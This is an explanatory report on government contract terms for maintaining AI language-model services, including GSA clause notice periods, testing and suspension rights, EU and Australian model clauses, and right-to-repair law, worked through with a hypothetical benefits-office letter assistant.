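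Anthropic provided a real set of dates this autumn. As Zava notes, on 30 September it notified developers that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 snapshot would retire on 30 November, and it recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead. Suppose the benefits office's assistant ran on that snapshot and its contract contained the GSA clause. If the integrator used all the time it was allowed and the office then tested for 30 days, the dates would be:

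| Date | What happens | Days until retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 30 September | Developer notifies its customers | 61 |
| Wednesday 7 October | Integrator passes the notice to the office | 54 |
| Friday 6 November | Office finishes a 30-day test | 24 |
| Monday 30 November | Developer retires the snapshot | 0 |

The last 24 days include Veterans Day, Thanksgiving and four weekends before the final Monday, which leaves 13 working days to fix whatever the test found and to switch over. The integrator could add an instruction to the system prompt, rerun the letters and check that the instruction had not made other kinds of reply worse. It could probably do this twice. If the developer had to retrain the model to fix a fault, the work would almost certainly run past the deadline. An office that rejected the successor would have the same 13 working days to find, test and install a different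 model.

The office can easily have less time. If a cloud host also took five business days to forward the notice to the integrator, the office would hear on 15 October, allowing for the Columbus Day holiday. It would have 46 days, and a 30-day test would leave 16. The integrator would still have met its deadline, because its five days start when it receives the notice.

Short notice would not leave an office enough time. If Microsoft gave only its minimum two weeks' notice of a new default version and the integrator took five business days to pass it on, an office that had not refused automatic upgrades would have one week left.

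The office can start testing before it receives a notice. A developer that recommends a successor already has one on sale, so an integrator could set up a test copy when the successor comes out, and the office could use its 54 days for repairs. The clause does not require the integrator to do this. Zava suggests that buyers look up the retirement date of every model they depend on, and ask the contractor to show them the upstream notice alongside its own migration plan.

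OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard and programming interface, which customers use to run sets of test cases against models, to shut down on 30 November as well. An office whose integrator kept its test letters there would have had to rebuild its test setup while trying to use it.

### Notice after a harmful change

A model can get worse while keeping the same name, for example if the developer adjusts a safety filter or the integrator edits the system prompt. In such cases, the clause requires the contractor to notify the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that materially increases bias, weakens guardrails or behavioural constraints, or degrades the performance or truthfulness of outputs. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and the harm it found.

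That account would help the office diagnose the problem, but it may come late. The seven-day reporting period starts when the contractor identifies the change as harmful, not when it makes the change. Suppose the developer alters a filter, and the integrator takes three weeks to realise that drafts have become worse. The integrator would then have seven more days to report it, and by that deadline the office would have received about 38,000 drafts since the change, nearly a month's worth. An integrator that never tested its drafts might never identify a harmful change, and so never owe a notice.

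It is also unclear what counts as worse. When OpenAI fixed the bug in how its systems encoded images, the readings of scanned letters improved, and this term would not have required an integrator to tell an agency. A successor model that writes better letters overall but omits appeal rights from some refusals is harder to classify. The developer's average scores might have gone up, and an integrator could honestly conclude that performance had not degraded, even though each refusal that omitted appeal rights created a legal problem for the office.

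The office can deal with this by listing in the contract the failures it considers unacceptable, such as a missing appeal deadline, a wrong income limit or a refusal to draft. The integrator would then have less to judge.

The March draft was stricter. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) describes a duty to give advance notice of material changes. Companies can fairly object to applying that duty to every change, because nobody can warn of a side effect they have not found, and a security fix should not wait for a notice period. But an integrator knows beforehand that it plans to rewrite a system prompt or change models, and giving notice of such changes only afterwards mainly benefits the contractor.

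### Testing, suspension and records of what agents did

The office would learn of many faults sooner if it tested for them itself, and paragraph (j) gives the government the right to do so. The government may run its own automated benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) on the system as the contractor has deployed and configured it for users, and the contractor must make best efforts to supply the tools and interfaces for this.

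The words "deployed and configured" are helpful because testing the live assistant covers the prompt, the documents and the filters as well as the model. If only the model were tested, an integrator could show that the developer's model scores well on housing questions while the integrator's own search keeps retrieving last year's regulation. Zava recommends trying this route during a pilot, because a demonstration on a separate copy would not show how the real service behaves.

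Contractors worried about tests they could not see. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) pointed out that under the June draft the government would assess models against its own benchmarks, and would not have to disclose them unless it took action against the contractor. Keeping the questions secret prevents a company from tuning its system to them, but it also makes repair harder. If the office told its integrator only that the assistant had failed on truthfulness, the integrator would have to guess which letters were wrong. An office can get most of the benefits of both secrecy and disclosure by keeping its main test set private and handing over a few failed examples.

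Under the final text, the government may assess a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content and other factors it chooses, and may suspend use "at any time". Will reports that in the June draft a suspension lasted "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", which tied it to a fault and gave the contractor some idea of how to end it. The final wording does neither. An agency needs the right to stop immediately when an assistant starts promising payments to people who are not eligible. But that right also lets the government switch off a system for reasons unrelated to its performance, as GSA did with Anthropic's models on USAi in February, months before this clause existed.

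Suspension is easier to use if the office has enough caseworkers to go back to drafting every letter by hand.

Records then help the agency find out what went wrong. For agentic systems, paragraph (f) requires a summary of the actions the system recorded along the way, which model handled the request, the sources it retrieved and which human reviewers had access. The agency must be able to get this through a documented programming interface. If an agent looked up the woman's housing case and gave the wrong reason for her reduced payment, the summary could show that the agent had retrieved an expired regulation. The office could fix that without changing the model.

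The clause adds a warning that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". This is sensible, because a record of which documents a system opened does not show how the model used them. The duty covers only what the system does and records, so a contractor whose system keeps poor logs can meet it with a poor summary. If a required function does not exist when the government signs, the contractor may develop it on a best-efforts basis and offer an interim substitute. A simple drafting assistant like the benefits office's may not count as agentic, so an office that wants these records should ask for them separately.

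### Which companies the duties reach

GSA's contract binds only the integrator. To extend the duties to other companies, the integrator has to repeat them in its own contracts with those companies, which lawyers call flowdown. The clause requires flowdown to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a language model that processes government data as part of the product. The integrator must use best efforts to vet them, keep evidence that they comply, and report any material violation of the clause to the contracting officer within 72 hours.

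According to Wiley, the term "subcontractor" covers companies that supply goods or services in connection with the contract and also process, transmit or handle government data.

If the developer of the benefits office's model runs it on its own computers, the developer handles every letter and is clearly a subcontractor. But if a cloud company runs the model under licence, on machines the developer cannot see into, the cloud company handles the letters and the developer arguably handles nothing. The change terms might then apply to the cloud company but not to the developer, even though the developer decides what goes into the next version and may also decide when to retire the old one.

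This follows from GSA's choice over the summer to remove the role definitions from its draft and tie the duty to data. The June draft assigned duties by role to developers, operators, integrators and service providers, including some with no government contract. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, told contractors to expect the requirements to apply throughout the supply chain. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes open models, objected in its comments that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

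Nvidia's principle works well for privacy, because a company cannot leak a letter it never sees. It works less well for maintenance, because the company can still break the office's assistant by retiring a model.

The same gap is wider for open-weight models. A developer that posted its weights on a website does not handle the office's data and may not know that the office exists. It owes the office no notice when it stops fixing the model, though the office would still have its copy of the weights. A contractor hosting that model for the office would handle the letters, so the clause would cover the contractor's own changes.

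Even where the duty flows down, a small integrator may not be able to get a large developer to sign. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that most contractors integrate or use a model they do not control, and cannot compel its developer to disclose what GSA wanted. The comments were written for companies that sell to the government, which have an interest in lighter duties, but the description fits the benefits office's integrator. The clause may help a little over time, because every integrator selling to federal agencies through GSA now needs similar promises, and a developer might find it easier to offer one standard set than to refuse each integrator.

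### How the text changed between March and October

GSA published the March draft as part of an update to its Schedule contracts and initially allowed only two weeks for comments. It then extended the deadline to 3 April and delayed the rollout. It published a second draft on 17 June, held a listening session in July, took comments until 3 August and posted the final text on 28 September.

| Term | 6 March draft | 17 June draft | Final text |
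|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Contracts where a language model processes government data | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Model changes | Advance notice of material changes; access to successors | Reasonable efforts to give 30 or 15 days with the successor | The same window; notice within seven days of identifying a harmful change |
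| Suspension | Until the contractor resolves the issues to the government's satisfaction | Until the contractor satisfactorily addresses performance issues | At any time |
| Companies reached | Contractor, subcontractors and "service providers" | Companies in named roles, such as developer or operator | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Foreign components | Banned | Preference for American AI, with risk-based screening | Contractors need not pass foreign-control terms down for fully open models and open-source components |

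Industry won most of the arguments about how broad the terms should be. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026) objected in the spring that a ban on foreign components was impractical because American companies rely on foreign developers, cloud infrastructure and open-source code. GSA replaced the ban with a preference in June. The law firm PilieroMazza wrote that the June draft covered fewer contractors but imposed far more detailed and enforceable duties on those it still covered.

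GSA's June draft also dropped licence wording that had appeared in the March draft. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the March draft would have let the government use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" throughout the contract. The Department of Defense had been demanding much the same from Anthropic, and GSA published the March draft a week after that dispute reached a crisis.

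Comments on the June draft were friendlier but still included complaints. The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but called the flowdown duties for open-weight developers unworkable and asked for a phased timetable (PSC 2026). GSA posted the final text three weeks before it took effect, though leaving existing contracts to the discretion of contracting officers softened the deadline.

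GSA gave the objectors part of what they wanted on open models. The final text separates fully open models, whose code and training data are public along with the weights, from open-weight models. Contractors do not have to pass requirements about foreign ownership and control down to the suppliers of fully open models, but this exception does not cover open-weight models. Few of the leading open models have public training data, so most do not qualify.

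Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies objecting to the June draft, and that the "unbiased AI principles" were a major complaint. The final clause mostly drops that phrase and instead requires the contractor to use reasonable efforts to build a model that answers factual questions accurately and objectively and indicates uncertainty. This is close to the definition of truth-seeking in the president's order, so GSA kept much of the substance of the principles. M-26-04 still binds the agencies that buy under the clause.

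*Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) objected to an absolute duty on "material change". The final wording covers only a material change that makes things materially worse. In *'Hallelujah'*, Will (2026) found that some earlier critics were relieved in October but still worried about how the terms would work in practice. A GSA spokesperson told Will that the agency was reducing duplicate compliance work and making the clause more workable commercially.

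The changes mostly moved risk from contractors to agencies, but the government gained the power to suspend a system without giving a reason. If the government terminates a contract for cause, the final text also gives it a limited share of the cost of removing the system, which a later section covers.

### No right to the old version

None of the change terms that Zava describes gives the agency a right to keep an old snapshot running or to return to it after a switch. The March and June drafts do not seem to have offered this right either. They provided for notice of a change and access to the successor. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes the June licence as covering the right to operate, access and integrate the model's available features, which is hard to read as including a version that its developer has withdrawn.

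An office can use its right to test to prove that the successor is worse and still have to choose between using it, moving to another model and writing the letters by hand. Suspension stops the new version but does not bring back the old one. The clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, but it does not promise continued access to the old version, and an integrator could not keep such a promise without the developer's agreement.

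A contracting officer could still negotiate a longer overlap in a particular contract, or the right to return to the old snapshot for a fixed time after a switch. The developer would have to agree to keep serving the old snapshot, and might well charge for this.

The omission is serious because a fault may surface only after the old snapshot is out of service. Suppose the benefits office switched to Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 30 November, after a month of testing on letters that happened not to include refusals of emergency payments. If the missing appeal rights took six weeks to show up in complaints, the office would find out around 11 January. The clause would let it suspend the assistant at once and entitle it to written notice within seven days of the integrator identifying the fault. But the old snapshot, which got those letters right, would have been out of service for six weeks.

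## Maintenance duties in European, state and other government contracts

A state office that finds the GSA clause too weak can borrow contract terms from other governments. The European Commission and Australia's federal government have published terms for buying AI that cover repair more fully than the GSA clause. The Australian terms include an optional right to go back to an earlier version of the system. The European Union's AI Act will also impose some maintenance duties on suppliers and agencies, regardless of their contracts. US states and cities mostly write their own terms or share templates.

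### What the EU model clauses require after delivery

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a schedule that a public buyer attaches to its main contract. "High-risk" is the AI Act's label for systems that could seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The clauses are voluntary, and the Commission does not treat them as its official position. According to the Oregon State Bar's *A resource map EU model clauses for AI procurement*, there is a lighter version for systems that are not high-risk but could still do harm.

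From delivery until the contract ends, the supplier must keep the system up to the standards in the schedule. If the supplier has reason to think the system falls short, it must correct the fault immediately and tell the buyer, whether or not the buyer has complained. It can't charge extra for this unless the parties agreed otherwise.

The value of that promise depends on an annex where the buyer sets the required level of accuracy. The benefits office could list its unacceptable failures there, such as a refusal that omits appeal rights. If it left the annex blank, it would have to argue that the assistant fell below "an appropriate level of accuracy".

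The supplier also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for work such as testing, handling data and reporting serious incidents. The buyer can ask for the latest version at any time. An office could use it to check whether its integrator retests the assistant after each change, and how often.

The system must log events automatically. The supplier keeps the logs it controls for the length of the contract and hands them over at the end. Real-time access to the logs is optional, but an office that expects to diagnose faults itself should choose it. The duty may not cover the cloud host's records, because the supplier does not control them.

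Another optional term requires the supplier to help the buyer explain to an affected person what part the system played in a decision, and to supply the technical information behind a particular output. For the woman whose housing payment fell, the integrator could produce the regulation that the search retrieved, the system prompt and the name of the snapshot. The term also covers source code and training data. An integrator that builds on another company's model has no training data for that model to hand over, and could not explain why the model chose one sentence over another.

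The buyer may audit the supplier once per calendar year, and again for any "substantial modification". It pays its own auditor, plus a reasonable fee for the supplier's time, but it owes no fee if the audit finds that the supplier broke the terms. The buyer then sets a reasonable deadline for repairs, and a supplier that misses it is automatically in default.

On request, the supplier must hand over the buyer's data sets in a common file format, including any versions the supplier has cleaned or labelled. For the office, that could include thousands of letters with caseworkers' corrections, which a replacement contractor would want for testing. The supplier must also hand over its own data sets, unless the parties exempt them in an annex.

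The clauses are weakest on warning the buyer about changes. The supplier must update its documents with each substantial modification and give them to the buyer, but it does not have to give notice beforehand. A change counts as substantial only if the supplier did not plan for it in its original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An integrator that listed future model upgrades in that assessment could therefore switch snapshots without triggering new documents, a fresh assessment or an extra audit. Some planned changes should be allowed without a new assessment, because repeating the whole assessment for every prompt edit would be unreasonable. The office could accept the listed model upgrades if the integrator agreed to rerun a set of test letters before each one and share the results.

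The procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, called the 2025 update "really minor" and found the accompanying commentary unhelpful on how to fit the clauses into the rest of a contract. This is a serious problem for a small office, because the clauses leave most payment, liability and termination terms to the main agreement.

### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

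The AI Act divides responsibility between a provider, which develops a system (or has one developed) and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it. If the benefits office were in an EU country, the integrator would be the provider of the letter assistant and the office would be the deployer. The company that trained the underlying model has separate duties, which began in August 2025. It must keep its technical documentation current and give integrators enough information to understand what the model can and can't do, but it does not have to keep an old snapshot running.

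The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that help public authorities decide whether to grant, reduce or withdraw benefits. The Act exempts systems that do only a narrow or preparatory task and do not materially influence the decision. An assistant that puts a caseworker's decision into plain English might qualify for the exemption, but one that calculates a benefit reduction and then drafts the letter announcing it almost certainly would not.

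The provider of a high-risk system must carry out post-market monitoring by collecting and analysing data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. If the provider has reason to think the system breaks the Act's requirements, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system and tell the deployers. When the system poses a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes, together with the deployer that reported the problem, and inform the authorities.

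A provider can therefore comply by switching the assistant off. This protects the people who receive the letters, but the office would then have to write 1,900 replies a day by hand. The model clauses give the buyer more because they require the supplier to bring the system into conformity.

Under the AI Act, the deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. Refusals that don't mention appeals would plausibly trigger this duty, since the people who receive them could lose their chance to challenge the decision. The GSA clause allows an agency to suspend a system but doesn't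 require it to.

### When an agency becomes the provider

An agency takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market (unless the contract allocates the duties differently), substantially modifies such a system, or puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use. An agency can easily do the last of these by accident. For example, an office might subscribe to a general chatbot for correspondence, and its staff might later start pasting in case files and asking who qualifies for housing support. The office would then have changed the system's purpose, and would probably be the provider of a high-risk system.

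Developers have good reason to leave the office in that position. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* describes draft Commission guidance under which companies that sell multi-purpose AI should exclude high-risk uses consistently in their documentation, marketing and contract terms, or face the high-risk duties themselves. The original provider must normally give a new provider the information and technical access needed to comply, but it owes neither if it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. The office could then have to document and assess the system without that information or access.

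The rule on modification also affects agencies that make their own repairs. If the office ran an open-weight model and retrained it on corrected letters, it could become the provider unless the original assessment had planned for the retraining. Replacing an expired regulation in the document store probably would not have this effect. The rule is reasonable, since a company that assessed one model cannot vouch for it after somebody else has changed it, but it also discourages repair by the agencies most capable of doing it. An office that wants to retrain its model should ask the integrator to include retraining in the original assessment.

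### The dates after the 2026 amendments

Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes the regulation as the first substantive amendment to the Act.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
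| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans; providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 must mark their output as AI-generated |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, including those that decide on benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The Commission had proposed that the countdown to these duties begin only once it confirmed that technical standards were ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Council and the European Parliament rejected this in favour of fixed dates, which an agency can at least write into a contract. If a European office signs a contract for an assistant this month, that contract will be the main source of these duties for the next year.

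According to Cuatrecasas, a system already in use when the high-risk duties begin is exempt from them until someone significantly changes its design. After that, the provider has to comply in full, including the conformity assessment. This gives agencies and suppliers a reason to leave an ageing system alone. Moving an assistant to a better model in 2028 might bring it under all the duties, while keeping the old one would not. The Act as adopted in 2024 limited this exemption for the public sector by requiring older high-risk systems meant for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030.

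### Australia's contract template

The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)* has the most detailed repair terms of the three. The agency, which sets technology policy for Australia's federal government, released the template in October 2025 (Pollock, *DTA exploring AI use in tender evaluations*, 2025). The template is guidance, and many of its terms are optional or have blanks for the buyer to fill in.

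A seller must repair a fault within a number of business days that the buyer specifies. The suggested starting point is five, taken from the agency's general technology contract. The seller pays for the repair unless the buyer caused the fault through negligence or improper use. If the seller misses the deadline, the buyer can do the work itself or hire someone else, and recover reasonable expenses. At the benefits office, five business days would still mean about 9,500 faulty drafts, so the office would want a way to stop the assistant in the meantime. The template requires the system to have a "circuit-breaker" that the buyer's own staff can use.

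The buyer can also demand a "cure plan" within five days that gives the root cause of a problem, a temporary workaround, a permanent repair and the time it will take. The plan would help the office judge whether the integrator had found the cause or was just adding sentences to the prompt.

Sellers must give 90 days' notice of changes, including retraining and tuning of the model, and must describe any effects on performance. The changed system must pass the same acceptance tests as the original. If it is materially worse, the buyer can demand a plan to fix it and eventually end the contract.

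An integrator that builds on a hosted model would often be unable to give 90 days' notice of a change. Anthropic gave 61 days' warning before retiring Claude Sonnet 4.5, so an integrator that forwarded the warning the same day would still be 29 days late. The template also counts correcting errors as a change. Read literally, it would require a seller to repair a fault within five business days and also announce the repair 90 days ahead. A buyer using these terms should exempt urgent fixes and say what happens when the model's developer sets the date of a change.

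The seller may use only an underlying model that the specification names or the buyer approves. It needs new approval for a change that would make the model fail the buyer's requirements, such as those on country of origin, ownership and where the data goes. If the specification named only a model family, a new snapshot might not need approval. If it named the exact snapshot, the contract would come close to pinning the model to that version.

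The optional rollback term is in the set of clauses for bespoke systems and for products that the seller also configures and monitors. That set would cover the letter assistant. Under this term, the seller must keep a stated number of earlier versions for a stated period, log the main differences between them, and return the system to one of them when the buyer asks. An integrator can easily do this for its own code and prompts, and for an open-weight model whose files it has kept. For a hosted model, its ability to do so depends on the developer, as it would under any contract.

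Some of the other terms require more than most sellers could deliver. One optional warranty requires the seller to promise that no update or retraining will reduce the system's performance in any way. No integrator could honestly promise that about a model it does not train. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic expectations about transparency and accuracy can prolong negotiations or make them fail. The service levels, by contrast, require too little. The agency suggests that a cloud service should be available 99.5% of the time each month, which allows about three and a half hours of downtime. That target measures only availability, so an assistant that stayed online but drafted incorrect letters all month would still meet it.

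The Digital Transformation Agency (2025) updated its AI policy for federal bodies from 15 December 2025. Each use of AI must now have an accountable officer, recorded in an internal register. This should help with the common problem of model retirement notices going to someone who has left.

| | EU model clauses | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Australian template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives notice of a change | Supplier, in updated documents after a substantial modification | Provider, when it takes corrective action | Seller, 90 days before the change |
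| Who may audit | Buyer or its auditor, yearly and for substantial modifications | Public authorities; the deployer gets no audit right | Buyer, people it authorises and the Auditor-General |
| Who must fix | Supplier | Provider, which may withdraw the system instead | Seller; the buyer may hire someone else if the seller is late |
| By when | Immediately, or by the deadline the buyer sets after an audit | Immediately | Within the number of business days in the contract |
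| At whose cost | Supplier's, unless agreed otherwise; buyer pays its auditor, and the supplier's time if the audit finds no breach | Provider pays to comply; the contract decides whether it can pass this on | Seller's, unless the buyer caused the fault; each side normally pays its own audit costs |

### Britain and the American states and cities

British guidance leaves more to the individual buyer. The government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) advise departments to plan for maintenance and support, testing throughout a system's life, knowledge transfer from the supplier, and the end of the system's use. The advice is good, but each department has to turn it into contract terms itself. Under a general rule in the Procurement Act 2023, public bodies must set at least three performance indicators for most contracts worth more than £5 million and assess the supplier against them at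 least once a year. For a letter assistant, a good indicator would be the share of refusal letters that correctly explain how to appeal, though a small assistant might well cost less than £5 million and so fall outside the rule. The Society for Computers & Law, a British professional body, has published *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), but they are written for EU law.

The California Department of General Services' *Generative AI ITGP* requires contractors to notify the state in writing if they deliver generative AI that they had not previously reported. They must also do so if they use unreported AI, including another company's, in work that materially affects how the system functions, the state's risk or the performance of the contract. They must immediately fill in a standard form. These rules should cover a supplier that quietly adds a chatbot to a case-management system. It is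 less clear whether they cover a new snapshot of a model the state already knows about, so the benefits office would still need a separate term on versions.

Local governments also share templates through the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies. The templates, which the city of San José hosts, include a standard vendor agreement, an AI policy and an incident response plan. The coalition suggests in its quick-start guide that an agency give the vendor agreement and a disclosure form to its purchasing team. As with the GSA clause, a vendor may find it easier to accept one standard set of terms than to negotiate with each customer.

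In the GovAI Coalition's disclosure form, the *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, the vendor describes the system's purpose, its training data and, for configurable features, every option and default setting. Staff diagnosing a later problem could compare the default settings with the current ones to see what had changed. But the form describes the system only as it was when the vendor filled it in, so an office should make the form part of the contract and require a new one whenever the model changes.

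Michigan's MiDAS system wrongly accused more than 34,000 unemployed people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. The Federation of American Scientists found that neither the $52 million contract for MiDAS nor the $78 million contract for its replacement had meaningful terms on transparency, bias testing or independent audits. It argues that such terms could have exposed the system's 93% false-positive rate. They would have helped only if the state had used them.

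### Small purchases and free tools

All these templates depend on someone negotiating a contract. Interviews by Johnson and colleagues show how this can fail to happen in US cities. The researchers held 19 interviews of 60 to 90 minutes between December 2023 and June 2024, and checked the answers against cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates. Seven of the eight cities they invited took part, and these came from all four regions of the country.

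Researchers found that cities buy AI under the same decades-old rules that they use for pencils and school buses. Below a certain price, employees can buy something without the reviews required for larger purchases, so they can acquire cheap or free AI without anyone in purchasing or technology looking at it. This is sensible for ordinary goods, but price is a poor guide to the risk of an AI tool. A caseworker using a free chatbot can draft the same wrong refusal as a system that cost millions, and the office would have no logs, no notice of changes and nobody to call for a repair.

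The researchers also found that vendors know much more than cities do about the systems they sell, which makes it harder for cities to negotiate maintenance terms, even for purchases that go through full review.

The study's sample leaned towards large cities and came mostly through people the researchers already knew. They did not interview vendors, and the last interview took place more than two years ago, when most of the cities were only starting to write AI rules. The study shows that the gap exists and how it arises, but not how much of the AI that cities use comes through it.

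An office can close part of the gap by reviewing AI tools whatever their price, at least when they will handle residents' letters or affect decisions about them. For bundled features, it can add a term like California's to its ordinary software contracts, requiring suppliers to report new AI added in updates. Neither measure would give the office much leverage over a free chatbot, because the developer offers the same terms to everyone. In that case, the office's realistic choices are to forbid using the chatbot for casework or to buy a version with a proper contract.

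The AI Act goes further than any template in this respect, because its definition of a provider includes companies that supply a system free of charge. The provider of a free tool built to assess benefit claims would have the same duties to monitor and correct it as the provider of a paid one. The provider of a free general chatbot whose terms rule out such uses would not have those duties, and a European office that let its caseworkers use the chatbot to assess claims could become the provider itself.

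## Which repair rights to ask for, and the dispute over them

Australia's template lets a buyer hire somebody else to fix a fault when the seller misses its deadline. The new contractor needs access to the faulty part, but the most important part of the benefits office's assistant sits on computers that the developer or its cloud host controls. Owners of tractors, phones and wheelchairs have had a similar argument with manufacturers for two decades, and have won laws that give them repair rights, meaning rights to the access, tools and documents needed to diagnose and fix a product. Some people now want such rights for AI.

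### What repair laws oblige a manufacturer to supply

The campaign began with independent car mechanics who could not get into manufacturers' diagnostic systems. By July 2026, 13 US states had some form of repair law, up from seven in September 2024, according to Faegre Drinker's *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (2026), a law firm's guide for manufacturers. Nine of the states cover consumer electronics. Maine and Massachusetts cover only cars, and Maryland and Nevada only wheelchairs and other mobility devices. Only Colorado also covers farm equipment. Congress has not passed a general repair law. In July 2026, however, the Federal Trade Commission settled a monopoly case against the tractor maker Deere & Company, which agreed to open its repair system to farmers and independent technicians for ten years.

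Most of the laws require a manufacturer to offer owners and independent repair shops the documentation, parts and tools for a repair on "fair and reasonable terms". Consumer Reports' *Model State Right-to-Repair Law* (2024), a template for legislators, spells out what that involves. Documentation includes circuit diagrams, troubleshooting guides and any security code or password the repair requires, and it is free unless the owner wants it on paper. Tools include software, such as a program that calibrates a new part, and must work without internet access or the manufacturer's permission. If an electronic lock blocks the repair, the manufacturer must supply the means to disable and reset it. The template also bans "parts pairing", in which software recognises a replacement part as unapproved and makes the device work badly or not at all. Oregon and Washington have enacted such bans.

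State repair laws have many exemptions, which can include medical devices, cars, farm machinery, game consoles and solar equipment, depending on the state. States also disagree about trade secrets. Minnesota exempts tools and parts if disclosing them would expose a trade secret or weaken cybersecurity, and Kansas protects trade secrets and source code. Texas protects trade secrets unless the information is necessary for the repair, and Maryland's wheelchair law has a similar limit.

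Manufacturers' obligations have other limits. The template does not require them to supply a part that they can no longer get themselves. Kansas and Texas let them give the customer a refund or a replacement product instead of the repair materials. California is stricter about how long support must last, requiring seven years after the last unit is made if the product costs more than $100.

The European Union's directive on repair, 2024/1799, has applied in member states since 31 July 2026. Manufacturers of listed products must repair them for a reasonable price even after the guarantee has run out, and generally may not use contract terms or software to obstruct repairs by others. The list includes washing machines, phones and servers. But the directive protects consumers, meaning people who buy for purposes outside their work, so it does not cover public agencies.

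None of these laws seems to give the benefits office a right to repair its assistant. Minnesota's applies to "any hardware product" that depends on digital electronics. The Consumer Reports template covers software only if the manufacturer delivers it with the equipment or loads it on, which does not happen with a hosted model. Government buyers may lack these rights even for hardware. The Consumer Reports template defines an owner as an "individual or business", and New York excludes equipment that companies sell only under contracts with businesses or governments. *Right to Repair Legislation*, a template for 2027 from the Repair Association, an advocacy group, excludes custom-made products that are not on general sale. In some states, then, the office might have no statutory right to repair even its own document scanners.

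### The Pentagon's dispute over repair data

The closest precedent for a government buyer is the US military's years-long dispute with contractors over who may fix its equipment. When the Department of Defense buys a weapon, it also negotiates for the technical data, such as drawings, maintenance instructions and software. CSIS's *Who Controls the Wrench* explains that acquisition rules encouraged the Department to leave long-term support to the manufacturer, so the manufacturer often controlled the data needed for repairs in the field.

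What the government may do with the data depends mainly on who paid to develop the product. If the government paid for all of it, it gets unlimited rights. If both sides paid, it normally gets "government purpose rights", which let it use the data and give them to another company for government work, but not for commercial sales. If the company paid, the government gets much narrower rights and usually cannot pass the data to a competing repairer. A statutory exception gives the government broad rights in data necessary for operation and maintenance, whoever paid, but it excludes detailed manufacturing data, and the two sides disagree about which data belong in each category. For commercial software, the Department generally takes the same licence as any other customer. This rule covers a language model that a developer trained with its own money and sells to everyone.

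Maintenance can make up as much as 70% of a weapons programme's total cost, according to a fact sheet from POGO, a watchdog group that campaigns for military repair rights. The fact sheet cites a Government Accountability Office finding that contractors sometimes bid low on purpose and recover the money through later support. Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines 'significant' issues* (July 2026) reported on a letter about the problem from the second-highest officer in the Marine Corps.

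The Army changed its policy first, in April 2025, when Hegseth directed it to put repair rights in all new contracts and seek them in existing ones, while preserving companies' intellectual property. According to TechNation, a trade magazine for technicians who maintain medical equipment, bills soon followed in both chambers of Congress. Both chambers then put provisions on repair in their versions of the 2026 defence authorisation act.

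Negotiators again took the right-to-repair provision out of the final defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 (Defense Daily, *‘Right To Repair’ Reforms Mostly Stripped From Final FY ‘26 NDAA*, December 2025). Its sponsors, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Tim Sheehy, blamed "career bureaucrats and corporate interests" (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren, Sheehy Blast Removal of Right to Repair from NDAA*, 2025). The act kept a weaker measure, which the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) described as a digital inventory of weapon-system technical data, meant to show where gaps in the data could delay maintenance.

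Section 1832 of the House version, which repair advocates disliked, was also removed. It might have led the military to pay for repair information by subscription, according to a WIRED report that the Libertarian Institute reposted in *No Right To Repair*. Advocates called this "data-as-a-service". An agency that uses a hosted model already pays for its whole system in roughly the same way.

The 2027 proposals go further. On 5 June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee adopted an amendment by Maggie Goodlander, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican. Breaking Defense (2026) called it one of the few points of agreement between the parties at the session. The amendment would make government purpose rights the default for technical data, software and software documentation that contractors deliver. A contractor that wanted tighter restrictions would have to justify them with clear and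 convincing evidence. According to IPO's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY2027 NDAA with Military Right-To-Repair Provisions*, the House committee's Republican chairman, Mike Rogers, objected that the government would gain overly broad rights to work that companies had paid for.

The Senate committee's bill has a similar default. It would also require companies to share parts and technical data, and let the military hire other companies to do repairs during wartime and contingency operations, according to Stars and Stripes (2026).

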